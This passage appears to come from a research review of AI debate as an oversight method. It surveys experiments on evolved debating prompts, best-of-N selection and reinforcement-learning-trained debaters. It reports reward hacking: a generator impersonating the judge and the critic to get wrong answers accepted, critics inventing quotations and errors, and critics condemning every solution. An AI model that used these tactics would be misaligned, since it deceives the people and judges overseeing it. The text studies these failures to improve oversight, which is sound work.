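In a run with the 72B model and three questions, the average rationality prompt grew from about ten words to more than 200, although the rewriter's instructions set a limit of 200. Most families followed the same trend, though emotional appeal did so less than the others. Prompts may have grown simply because longer ones give better advice. Reedi and colleagues also point out that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, although the 150-word limit on each argument should have left little room for that bias. They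 also suggest that models may drift towards a particular length whenever they rewrite a text many times, whether or not the extra words help.

StaticGen cannot distinguish between these explanations because it removes both selection and repeated rewriting. A better control would rewrite prompts for 20 generations but choose the survivors at random. If those prompts also grew to 200 words and began to include claims of expertise and consensus, the change would come from the rewriter's habits. Otherwise, it would be much more likely that the judge had been rewarding such claims.

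### What solving the game would add

Because Elo is essentially an average, deception could have the highest rating and still never be used in equilibrium. Suppose that rationality beats deception in 55% of debates and beats all other prompts in 60%, while deception beats those other prompts in 75%. Deception has the higher average, 60% against 57.5%, because it does better against weak opponents. But rationality beats every other prompt, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to use rationality. The published ratings fit this case, but they would fit just as well if deception beat rationality directly or if the leading families formed a cycle.

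Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for cycles. Write p(i, j) for the chance that prompt i beats prompt j. Elo ratings can reproduce the whole table only if, for every three prompts,

ln[p(i, j)/p(j, i)] + ln[p(j, k)/p(k, j)] + ln[p(k, i)/p(i, k)] = 0.

The sum is 0.81 for the invented game between honest evidence, authority and fabrication. Running the test on rationality, authority and deception would show whether deception's late lead was a real overall advantage or one phase of a cycle. Estimated win rates would never give a sum of exactly zero, so a researcher would also have to check whether the sum differs from zero by more than sampling error.

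The tournaments themselves are a poor source for this because a Swiss tournament with 35 prompts leaves 83% of the pairs unplayed in each generation. Filling the gaps with Elo predictions would assume that there are no cycles, and such predictions are useless in cyclic games according to *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019). However, Reedi's thesis reports that the 15 finalists in each condition were tested against all others on every question. If the individual verdicts still exist, a researcher could use them to solve the game between the finalists without running new debates.

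She would add up the equilibrium weights by family and use the answer key to calculate the judge's accuracy at equilibrium, which can't be worked out from the ratings or the gaps. She could also split the table by side to see whether deception helps mainly debaters who defend false answers. If she also played the missing pairs from earlier generations, she could find out whether accuracy at equilibrium rose or fell as the prompts evolved. Only the runs with 100 questions are large enough for this. With three or five questions, the equilibrium would depend mostly on which stories were sampled.

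The finalists may not be the right prompts to use when solving for an equilibrium, because selection by Elo can discard a prompt that beats the leader. Selection by Elo also narrows the search over time. Liu and colleagues simulated a series of models in which each new model had to achieve the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skills the initial questions tested most, because that was the quickest way to raise an average, whereas they kept a wider range of skills under ratings based on an equilibrium. DebateQD's separate prompt families protect it from the worst of this narrowing, but five different ideas within the deception family still became variations on a single idea.

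An equilibrium computed from the table would also leave out any kind of strategy missing from the original list of prompts. A researcher should therefore add a family of prompts that tell the debater to argue honestly, including some that tell it to check the opponent's quotations, and let the rewriter improve them over the same 20 generations.

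## Experiments that pick the most persuasive of many arguments

A debating prompt stays the same for every question, so a search over prompts favours advice that works in general. Best-of-N selection instead leaves the prompt unchanged, has the debater write many versions of each argument, and keeps the one the judge finds most persuasive. It needs no training, and an experimenter can apply it to one side at a time to measure how the judge's accuracy changes as that side's arguments are selected more heavily for persuasiveness.

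### Selection as a best response

Suppose a debater reads its opponent's speech, writes ten replies and has the judge score each. The top-scoring reply is its best response among those ten. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated how strong this selection method is. If the same model writes one more reply, each of the eleven is equally likely to score highest, so the selected reply has a 10 in 11 chance of beating the extra one. With n samples, the chance is n/(n+1). No other way of reweighting the model's replies improves this win rate by more than a percentage point while staying as close to the model's normal output.

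The debater won't necessarily win ten debates out of eleven, because the opponent defends a different answer and may have the better case. Picking the best of n replies makes any given reply at most n times as likely as before. If a model writes a particular lie once in 10,000 attempts, picking the best of ten raises that to at most once in 1,000.

As the number of samples n grows, selecting the solution the judge scores highest can raise accuracy and then lower it. In an invented example, a model solves a problem correctly in 40% of attempts and makes an ordinary mistake in 58%. The other 2% are wrong solutions that the judge scores above correct ones. The selected solution is then correct with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.58ⁿ, which is 40% for one sample, 85% for six, 67% for twenty and 36% for fifty. The judge's score for the selected solution rises throughout.

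*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. If it has risen and begun to fall, more samples will not raise it again. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows such a rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

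Judges also find it harder to pick the best of several candidates than to compare two. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), models judging research agents became less accurate when they had to find the one sound candidate among four to seven flawed ones. Part of that drop is expected because each additional candidate gives the judge another chance to err. If comparisons were independent, a judge who is right in 80% of them would prefer the sound candidate to all of five flawed ones only 33% of the time.

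### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Khan and colleagues used selection to build 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models, either by best-of-N or by having a model criticise and rewrite its arguments. Like the judge, the model that picked the arguments could not read the story. In a tournament, the more persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the true answer. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

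When debaters picked the best of 16 arguments, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% with a consultant and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time, respectively. As consultants chose from more arguments, they got better at defending wrong answers, and the judges they advised became less accurate. Julian Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that consultants could exploit the model judge too easily, since it believed them about 90% of the time. The result for debate also held in later work by Arnesen and colleagues, who used a better-calibrated judge and trained their debaters instead of selecting arguments.

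These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of selection. The strongest predictor of persuasiveness was which language model the debater used, and a more capable model may find better evidence. The debaters also spoke simultaneously, so they could not select a reply to their opponent's current speech. According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group, Khan and colleagues put a placeholder in the opponent's turn while choosing arguments. Arcadia has since built a version in which each side answers an optimised opponent.

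### Selecting solutions that survive criticism

In Arcadia Alignment's 2026 experiment, a proposer writes a solution to an open-ended problem, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer replies. A weaker judge then assesses whether the solution is correct. The main result is proposer accuracy, or how often the selected solution is correct. This differs from judge accuracy because a judge that is often wrong can still rank good solutions above bad ones.

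For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500 per problem. The judge, usually a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, gave the probability that each solution was correct. From these scores, Arcadia Alignment could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more text. Picking the best of n from a pool of N chooses the item with rank r, counting up from the worst, with probability

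(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50, the top item has an 18% chance of being selected at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20.

The calculation first weights the critic's critiques of each solution, giving the most weight to those that lower the judge's score the most. The weighted average score becomes the solution's value, and the proposer selects among solutions by that value. As both sides select more strongly, the proposer's choice approaches the solution that scores highest against its most damaging critique.

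The experiment covered 28 problems: programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. Arcadia Alignment chose problems that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. On the ten programming problems, increasing the number of samples from one to twenty against the judge alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, as in the invented example. On the puzzles, the same increase raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

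Adding a critic to the programming debates lowered the win rate, raised accuracy, and eliminated the decline under selection. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs. To check whether debate helped only by adding text, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer a larger thinking budget instead. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

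Surprisingly, letting the critic select its arguments made little difference. Across the three kinds of problem, proposer accuracy was about the same whether the critic chose from ten critiques or did not choose at all, and the small gains on the programming problems were not statistically significant. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 problems chosen at random. *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

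This is only weak evidence that a stronger critic is useless. Under heavy selection, the result depends on only a few critiques, so the estimates are noisier where a stronger critic would matter most. The proposer may also not have exploited the judge enough for a better critic to matter. Even without selection, the critic was already strong, because each solution's value was an average over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging ones added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging out the judge's errors.

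The results of individual debates are more mixed. Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because the stronger critics could compute an input on which the code fails. In one problem, the program must calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every vertex of a tree. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small trees and decided that the formula matched them all, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique lowered this to zero with a tree of two branches, each one step long. The formula gives 6 for this tree, but the critic said the right answer was 4.

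The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one end of the tree, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critic found a real counterexample but made a mistake in explaining it, so the judge rejected a wrong solution partly for a wrong reason. This counts as a success when measuring proposer accuracy, so that measure can't show whether debaters argue truthfully.

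The instructions forbade the critic to concede, even when the solution was correct, and forbade the proposer to concede in its rebuttal when the solution was wrong. On another programming problem, even in the strongest critique, the critic offered two test inputs and then admitted that the code handled both correctly. The debaters also could not reason out of the judge's sight, so a critic might list several false flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

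### What changes when the judge learns

The judge in these experiments never learned from the debates it saw. A 2026 experiment compared such a frozen judge with one that did learn, using a new version of the pixel game from the original debate proposal. According to OpenAI, the judge in the original game was trained only on randomly chosen pixels, so it had no experience of pixels chosen to persuade it.

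In the new version, a judge sees four of an image's 36 cells. A consultant names what the image shows and picks all four cells. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four. The researchers varied the players' strength with quantilizers, which rank the options and choose at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 the choice is random, and as q shrinks the player approaches always taking the best option. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under random choice, so choosing from the top tenth makes an option at most ten times as likely, the same limit as picking the best of ten.

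The experiment used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). It also used a version of each set with simple statistical differences between the classes removed. The table shows, for two of these six cases, how often the first player named the right class.

| Judge and protocol | Digits | Clothing, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge, random evidence | 93.5% | 72.5% |
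| Frozen judge, strongest consultant | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Frozen judge, strongest two-turn debate | 95.3% | 73.3% |
| Learning judge, consultant | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Learning judge, two-turn debate | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |

With random evidence, the player names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. A stronger consultant finds the rare sets that mislead the judge. Debate largely prevented this, and at full strength it beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points across the six cases. But when each protocol used its best strength, debate's lead shrank to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. So the opponent helped mostly by stopping the first player from exploiting the judge, which random evidence does just as well. This depends on the task, since four random patches of an image reveal a lot about it, but four random lines of a story would rarely answer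 a question such as what Paul is doing in Tangier.

The learning judge trained on the true class of each image while the players kept adjusting to the judge. It also saw which class the first player had named. With this judge, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. The judge mostly learned to accept the first player's claim, while still penalising claims that the visible cells contradicted, and that was enough to keep most claims true. The comparison with the frozen judge isn't exact, because the learning judge had a different design and the players facing it searched only 1,296 combinations.

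### A payoff table for a judge who learns

A payoff table for debating prompts normally assumes that the judge doesn't change. In the hypothetical game between honest evidence, authority and fabrication, a judge who learned to discount invented quotations could remove fabrication's small advantage and make the equilibrium entirely honest. But a judge who then saw only honest debates might stop checking quotations, and fabrication could become advantageous again.

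A researcher could find the table's equilibrium, train the judge on debates drawn from it, score the debates again and repeat until neither the judge nor the equilibrium changes. Repeating is cheap if the judge stays silent during debates and the debaters don't use its scores to select arguments, because the transcripts then stay the same and only the verdicts need replacing. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, judging cost about $3 per problem, against $500 for writing the arguments. However, a judge that learns is in effect a third player, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games no longer cover the whole process, which might never settle.

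Training the judge also requires known answers. Anthropic (2023) described a design for debate in which researchers train the judge extensively on questions whose answers they know, in the hope that judge and debaters together learn norms that lead to accurate verdicts. Those norms may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer, and debate was supposed to solve that problem. A table made with a frozen judge is still useful for finding that judge's weaknesses, but it may exaggerate both the rewards of deception and the benefit of having an opponent.

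### What selection finds and what it misses

Selection can find an argument that works on only one question, such as the two-branch tree that disproved the guessed formula, which no general debating prompt contains. But Arcadia Alignment used one set of instructions per role for each kind of problem and did not test how much the wording mattered, which is what a payoff table measures. A researcher could combine the two methods by entering each prompt in the table twice, once with a single sample and once with the best of ten. If fabrication gained more from selection than honest evidence did, an equilibrium that looked honest with single samples might not hold with the best of ten.

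She could also solve a small game between the sampled arguments themselves. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this for ordinary chatbot replies, using the same kind of linear program as for prompts. They prove that, with enough samples, the exploitability of the resulting mix against any reply at all is at most

3 × ε × C,

where ε is the typical error of the model that compares replies and C works out as one divided by the probability of the rarest possible reply. Exploitability can't exceed 1 here, so with a typical error of five percentage points the guarantee means something only if every possible reply has a probability above 15%. Free text is nowhere near that. Hosseini and colleagues also show that in the worst case no method based on sampling can do much better.

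Selection also starts over on each question, so the model cannot develop a habit from it. Arcadia Alignment warns that reinforcement learning might instead reward a trick that works on the judge whatever the question. Such a trick would rarely appear among 50 samples if the model almost never tries it, but training could make it routine.

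## Experiments that train debaters by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model argues many debates, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make winning arguments more likely. A payoff table for prompts assumes that the weights stay fixed, so training could make the table obsolete. A trained model might ignore its instructions, or win by a method that no prompt in the table describes. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported that training an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates about *QuALITY* stories raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. Their debaters had to defend assigned answers, whereas in more recent experiments on mathematics problems, the model gives its own answer and a critic attacks it.

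### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. As the generator, the model writes a solution, and as the critic, it argues against that solution. A smaller model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of the judge's votes that it wins, and the critic gets the rest. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it writes. The researchers use the true answers only to measure accuracy.

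For each problem, the training algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random and has the model write several versions of it. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict, then makes the versions that earned higher rewards more likely. Each update is therefore a small step towards a best response to the other role's current strategy.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one generator with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the true answers. The second shows roughly what the model could achieve with a perfect judge. The real judge is only a little weaker than the model it oversees. It solves about 67% of the problems by itself, and the generator starts just below that level and soon passes it.

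### Accuracy with and without a critic

On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when rewards came from the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and a perfect one.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also measured each run at its best stretch, using the same data to choose the stretch and to measure it. Debate stays near its peak for longer, so it has more chances of a lucky stretch. The reported intervals imply that chance moves a single run's figure by about one percentage point, so luck could explain part of debate's two-point advantage.

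After accuracy peaked, the generator trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful than one that briefly reaches a slightly higher accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61. If the generator then learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 correct and 27 wrong solutions, the MCC falls to 0.20, although 72% of the verdicts are still right. In the real experiment,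 the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

The unopposed generator's main trick was to impersonate the judge or the absent critic, Bob. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters one at a time on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, which gives 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after some of the others are done. The generator followed its solution with comments in the voices of Bob and the judge,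 including "Bob can't find flaws," and the real judge accepted the answer.

A prompt could easily describe this trick, but none of DebateQD's 35 starting prompts did. The trick also affected the judge directly. During training, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the generator's steps.

### Why tricks carry over to new problems

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, hacking began sooner. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was also smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they came from the true answers. The researchers attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is specific to particular kinds of problem. A model can therefore learn from relatively few examples to fool the judge on any problem. This adds to the suspicion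 that DebateQD's persuasion prompts carried over well to new questions because they relied on general-purpose tricks.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and it later hacked the judge more severely than before. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the generator did no better than having no critic. In the experiments that selected among sampled arguments, by contrast, a critic that made no selection was nearly as useful as one that did. Over a long training run, a generator can perhaps learn a fixed critic's blind spots, which is much harder to do by picking from 50 samples.

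### A payoff table of checkpoints

If both players improve at the same pace, the generator's win rate stays constant and training appears to have stopped. To check whether this was happening, Kenton and colleagues saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, during a run with a 100-word limit on critiques. Each generator debated three critics, one from the same point in training, one from 5% of the run earlier and one from 5% later. These matchups form a small meta-game in which each strategy is a full set of model weights. While both players are still learning, the generator's win rates might look like this (the numbers are invented).

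| | Generator at 20% | Generator at 25% | Generator at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 20% | 60% | 63% | not played |
| Critic at 25% | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| Critic at 30% | not played | 57% | 60% |

Later generators do better against the same critic (along each row), and later critics do better against the same generator (down each column). The generator still wins 60% of the time whenever the two are equally far through training. Either player in the pair at 25% of training could gain 3 points by switching to its later version, so that pair's exploitability is at least 6 points.

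In the actual table, the generator improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling. This is some evidence against a slow cycle, in which each player keeps finding replies to the other's latest habits, because such a cycle would look like endless progress in a table that compares neighbouring checkpoints.

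However, the table leaves out most pairings. With 20 checkpoints, it would contain 58 of the 400. It would not show, for example, that an early critic might beat a late generator that has forgotten how to answer that critic's arguments. Like any table of win rates, it also does not measure accuracy.

A lack of progress also does not prove that the players have nothing left to gain. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it learned slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. The critic's early plateau in the main experiment may therefore reflect a poor learning signal. UK AISI's proposed check, in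 which one player trains further against a frozen opponent, would test for equilibrium more directly.

### What the critic learned

The critic sometimes did what supporters of debate hope for. In one problem, the generator had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers, and answered about 15.86. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no positive real numbers produce this value. The judge tried and failed to find the true minimum, about 15.97, but it confirmed the objection and rejected the solution.

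Many other critiques were less honest. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. In one case, it claimed that a complete and correct solution to a logarithm problem contained an "outcome-changing error". The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

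The critic's most effective tactic was to write long critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. According to the team's post about the experiment, accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but the generator's accuracy held up.

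The length limit on critiques works by removing strategies from the game, so the favourable results apply only to debates with short critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. A short critique may also leave no room to explain a subtle error. DebateQD also limited arguments to 150 words, and a payoff table computed under such a limit might be very different without it.

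Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the generator's solution, claimed that the generator had misread the question, and put its claims in bold or capitals. The critic easily swayed the judge, even though the judge could see the solution. A program that compares quotations with the original, like the one in the *QuALITY* debates, would have exposed the invented ones.

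The weaker judge stayed more reliable when the generator could rebut the critique, and was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was with a critique alone. But the generator's rebuttals became as aggressive as the critiques, with capitals and accusations against Bob.

In their post, Kenton and colleagues accept some of this dishonesty by design. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic, which they compare to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. By that standard, a lying critic is acceptable if it makes the generator's answers more accurate. They still consider the critic's behaviour the most pressing limitation of their work, because a rule that stops it from bluffing may also stop it from raising serious objections. A supervisor who read the debates after training, instead of only the first answer, would be reading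 a critic trained to object to everything.

### Why the instructions stopped mattering

Kenton and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction for the critic. In the first, they told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer, and warned that misleading the judge would be "a direct failure" of the role. In the second, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. After training, both critics behaved alike, objecting to nearly everything and exploiting small ambiguities.

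They also told some generators to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training, these generators followed the instruction, but not always skilfully. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", where the judge could see it. Another showed that its method produced no solution, then gave 1,024 as its answer. The judge nearly accepted this because it miscalculated an eighth root and then asserted that 1,024 was the known answer, but it corrected itself. Later in training, the generators stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. They reached about the same peak accuracy as generators with ordinary instructions.

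The rewards explain both outcomes. An honest critic that confirms a correct solution gives nearly all the votes to the generator, while one that objects may win a few. Training therefore makes objections more common, whatever the critic's instructions. A generator that answers wrongly loses whenever the judge notices, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

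Training did not stop a critic from following dishonest instructions when doing so was rewarded. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weaker judge, it invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so throughout training, because the judge accepted them. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

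A prompt's name is therefore a poor guide to what a trained debater will do, but the win rates in a payoff table of prompts may be a good one. Training is likely to produce fabricated evidence if the judge tends to favour it over honest evidence, even when the prompt calls for honesty. It may also produce honest arguments from a dishonest prompt if those arguments win. Kenton and colleagues caution, however, that a dishonest prompt is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so easily.

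### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Another experiment in 2026 used similar roles and reached a less reassuring result. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The critic spoke once in one version, while another version let the generator reply before the critic spoke again at the end. The main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

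The generator's accuracy rose in both versions and ended higher than without a critic but lower than with rewards based on the true answers, though each method was run only once. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, the methods hardly differed, because that judge was nearly perfect from the beginning.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After the first 50 steps of training, the Llama judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

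A generator can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct solutions, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards those that did better than average. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions but 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average, so the generator learns to write them, though more slowly because most attempts receive none. If the critic wins every time, all attempts get the same reward and the generator has nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

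The team behind the MATH experiment attributes the contrast to the rules, under which the critic gains only from rejections and always speaks last. Kenton and colleagues attribute it to the choice of task. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems, which they think led the other team to weaken it artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had a lot of room to improve at both solving and criticising.

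Neither explanation is enough by itself. Kenton and colleagues' main debates have the same two rules, yet their judge stayed reliable. Their own critic dominated on harder problems once it could write as much as it liked. Critique length may be part of the answer, since 768 tokens is nearly 600 words, about four times Kenton and colleagues' limit. The judges also differed in strength. Separating these causes would require varying the word limit, the judge and the difficulty of the problems one at a time.

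### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under the rules of prover-estimator debate, which neither mathematics experiment used. The prover defends an answer to a *QuALITY* question, the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims, and a more capable model acting as an oracle decides whether the last subclaim is true.

Guan and Hou mainly used Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and also tried 3 billion and 8 billion. They updated the estimator in every round to reduce its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that the subclaim was true, and y is 1 if the oracle labeled the subclaim true and 0 if not. An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth round, so in a run of 100 rounds it changed at most 20 times.

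The prover hardly changed during training. This is a simpler result than the one reported in the abstract, that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative equilibria. The prover's KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much training has altered the probabilities of what it writes, stayed almost flat. Its average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and close to zero with the larger ones. Guan and Hou observe in their results that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The smallest model's estimator was right about 60% of the time, with no clear upward trend.

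A sample debate shows that the 3-billion-parameter model had little to learn from. The first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and the second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had the full passage. If the subclaims do not support the answer, the oracle's verdict on the last one is weak evidence of whether the answer is right, so using that verdict to reward the prover is close to rewarding it at random.

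Guan and Hou conclude that the guarantees of game theory do not automatically carry over to models trained to debate by reinforcement learning. That is a useful warning, but their evidence cannot establish their further claim that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They had little computing power, kept the debates shallow and did not test arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw. Their debaters also never moved far from their starting strategies, so we cannot tell which equilibrium they would have reached.

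Scaling up their set-up would take a lot of compute, since the 8-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 rounds. Guan and Hou suggest fixing the parts in order instead. They would first make sure the oracle gives consistent verdicts, then collect subclaims that follow from one another, and then train the estimator on those until its probabilities are reliable. After that they would train both players together, leaving hidden flaws for last.

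## Tests of judges: when misleading arguments win

Every entry in a payoff table records judges' verdicts, so a misleading prompt gets weight at equilibrium only if the judge rewards it. In tests of judges, researchers have varied who judges, what the judge can check and what the judge believed beforehand. These experiments suggest which tricks a search for new prompts would probably find, though they don't solve a game over prompts.

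### Fact-checks that help the liar

In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. The debaters could read a page-length description of each world, but the judge could not. Each question, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy, had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The judge was either another copy of the same model or an 8B Llama model. The judge could ask an oracle a limited number of questions. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

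| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The 70B judge was almost always right when it could check nothing. With two checks, its errors rose from 6 to 30 in 318 debates. With twenty checks it made no errors, but this was in only 39 debates. If its error rate were the same as with five checks, it would still get all 39 right about one time in eight.

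The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected it. The judge once asked the oracle whether a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then treated the confirmation as a reason to prefer that side. The human judge in the debate about Paul made a similar mistake by trusting a verified but misattributed quotation.

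The experimenter was unsure how much this counts against debate. A better oracle might remove the first problem, and the second was already much rarer with the larger judge. But people also misread fact-checks and trust irrelevant truths, so more capable judges may make the same mistakes. The experimenter also couldn't tell whether the errors came from the gap between judge and debaters or from the models' absolute ability. The 8B model may be too weak to follow good arguments, and the 70B model may be too weak to write subtly wrong ones.

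The published sample debate suggests that the dishonest debater was a mild opponent. It accepted that the state's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output and that the state's rival had lost toll revenue, and argued only that these facts mattered less than they seemed. A debater prompted to fabricate could have denied both facts. The 1.9% figure may therefore be much too low for a judge facing the best available deception.

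The 8B judge's mistake also suggests prompting a debater to fill its speeches with true, easily checked facts that are irrelevant to the question, which nobody seems to have tried. No rule prevents this in free-form debate, where debaters may argue as they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of that format.

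### Checking a critic or taking its word

A judge can also go wrong when nothing is hidden from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic from the same model family decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge ruled on whether it was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic.

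They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions is high only if the judge accepts most of them and little else, and the score for wrong solutions works the same way for rejections. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The table shows how much macro-F1 changed from consultancy to debate, in points on a 100-point scale. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed set of debates where its verdict was correct.

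| Debater and judge | Change with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
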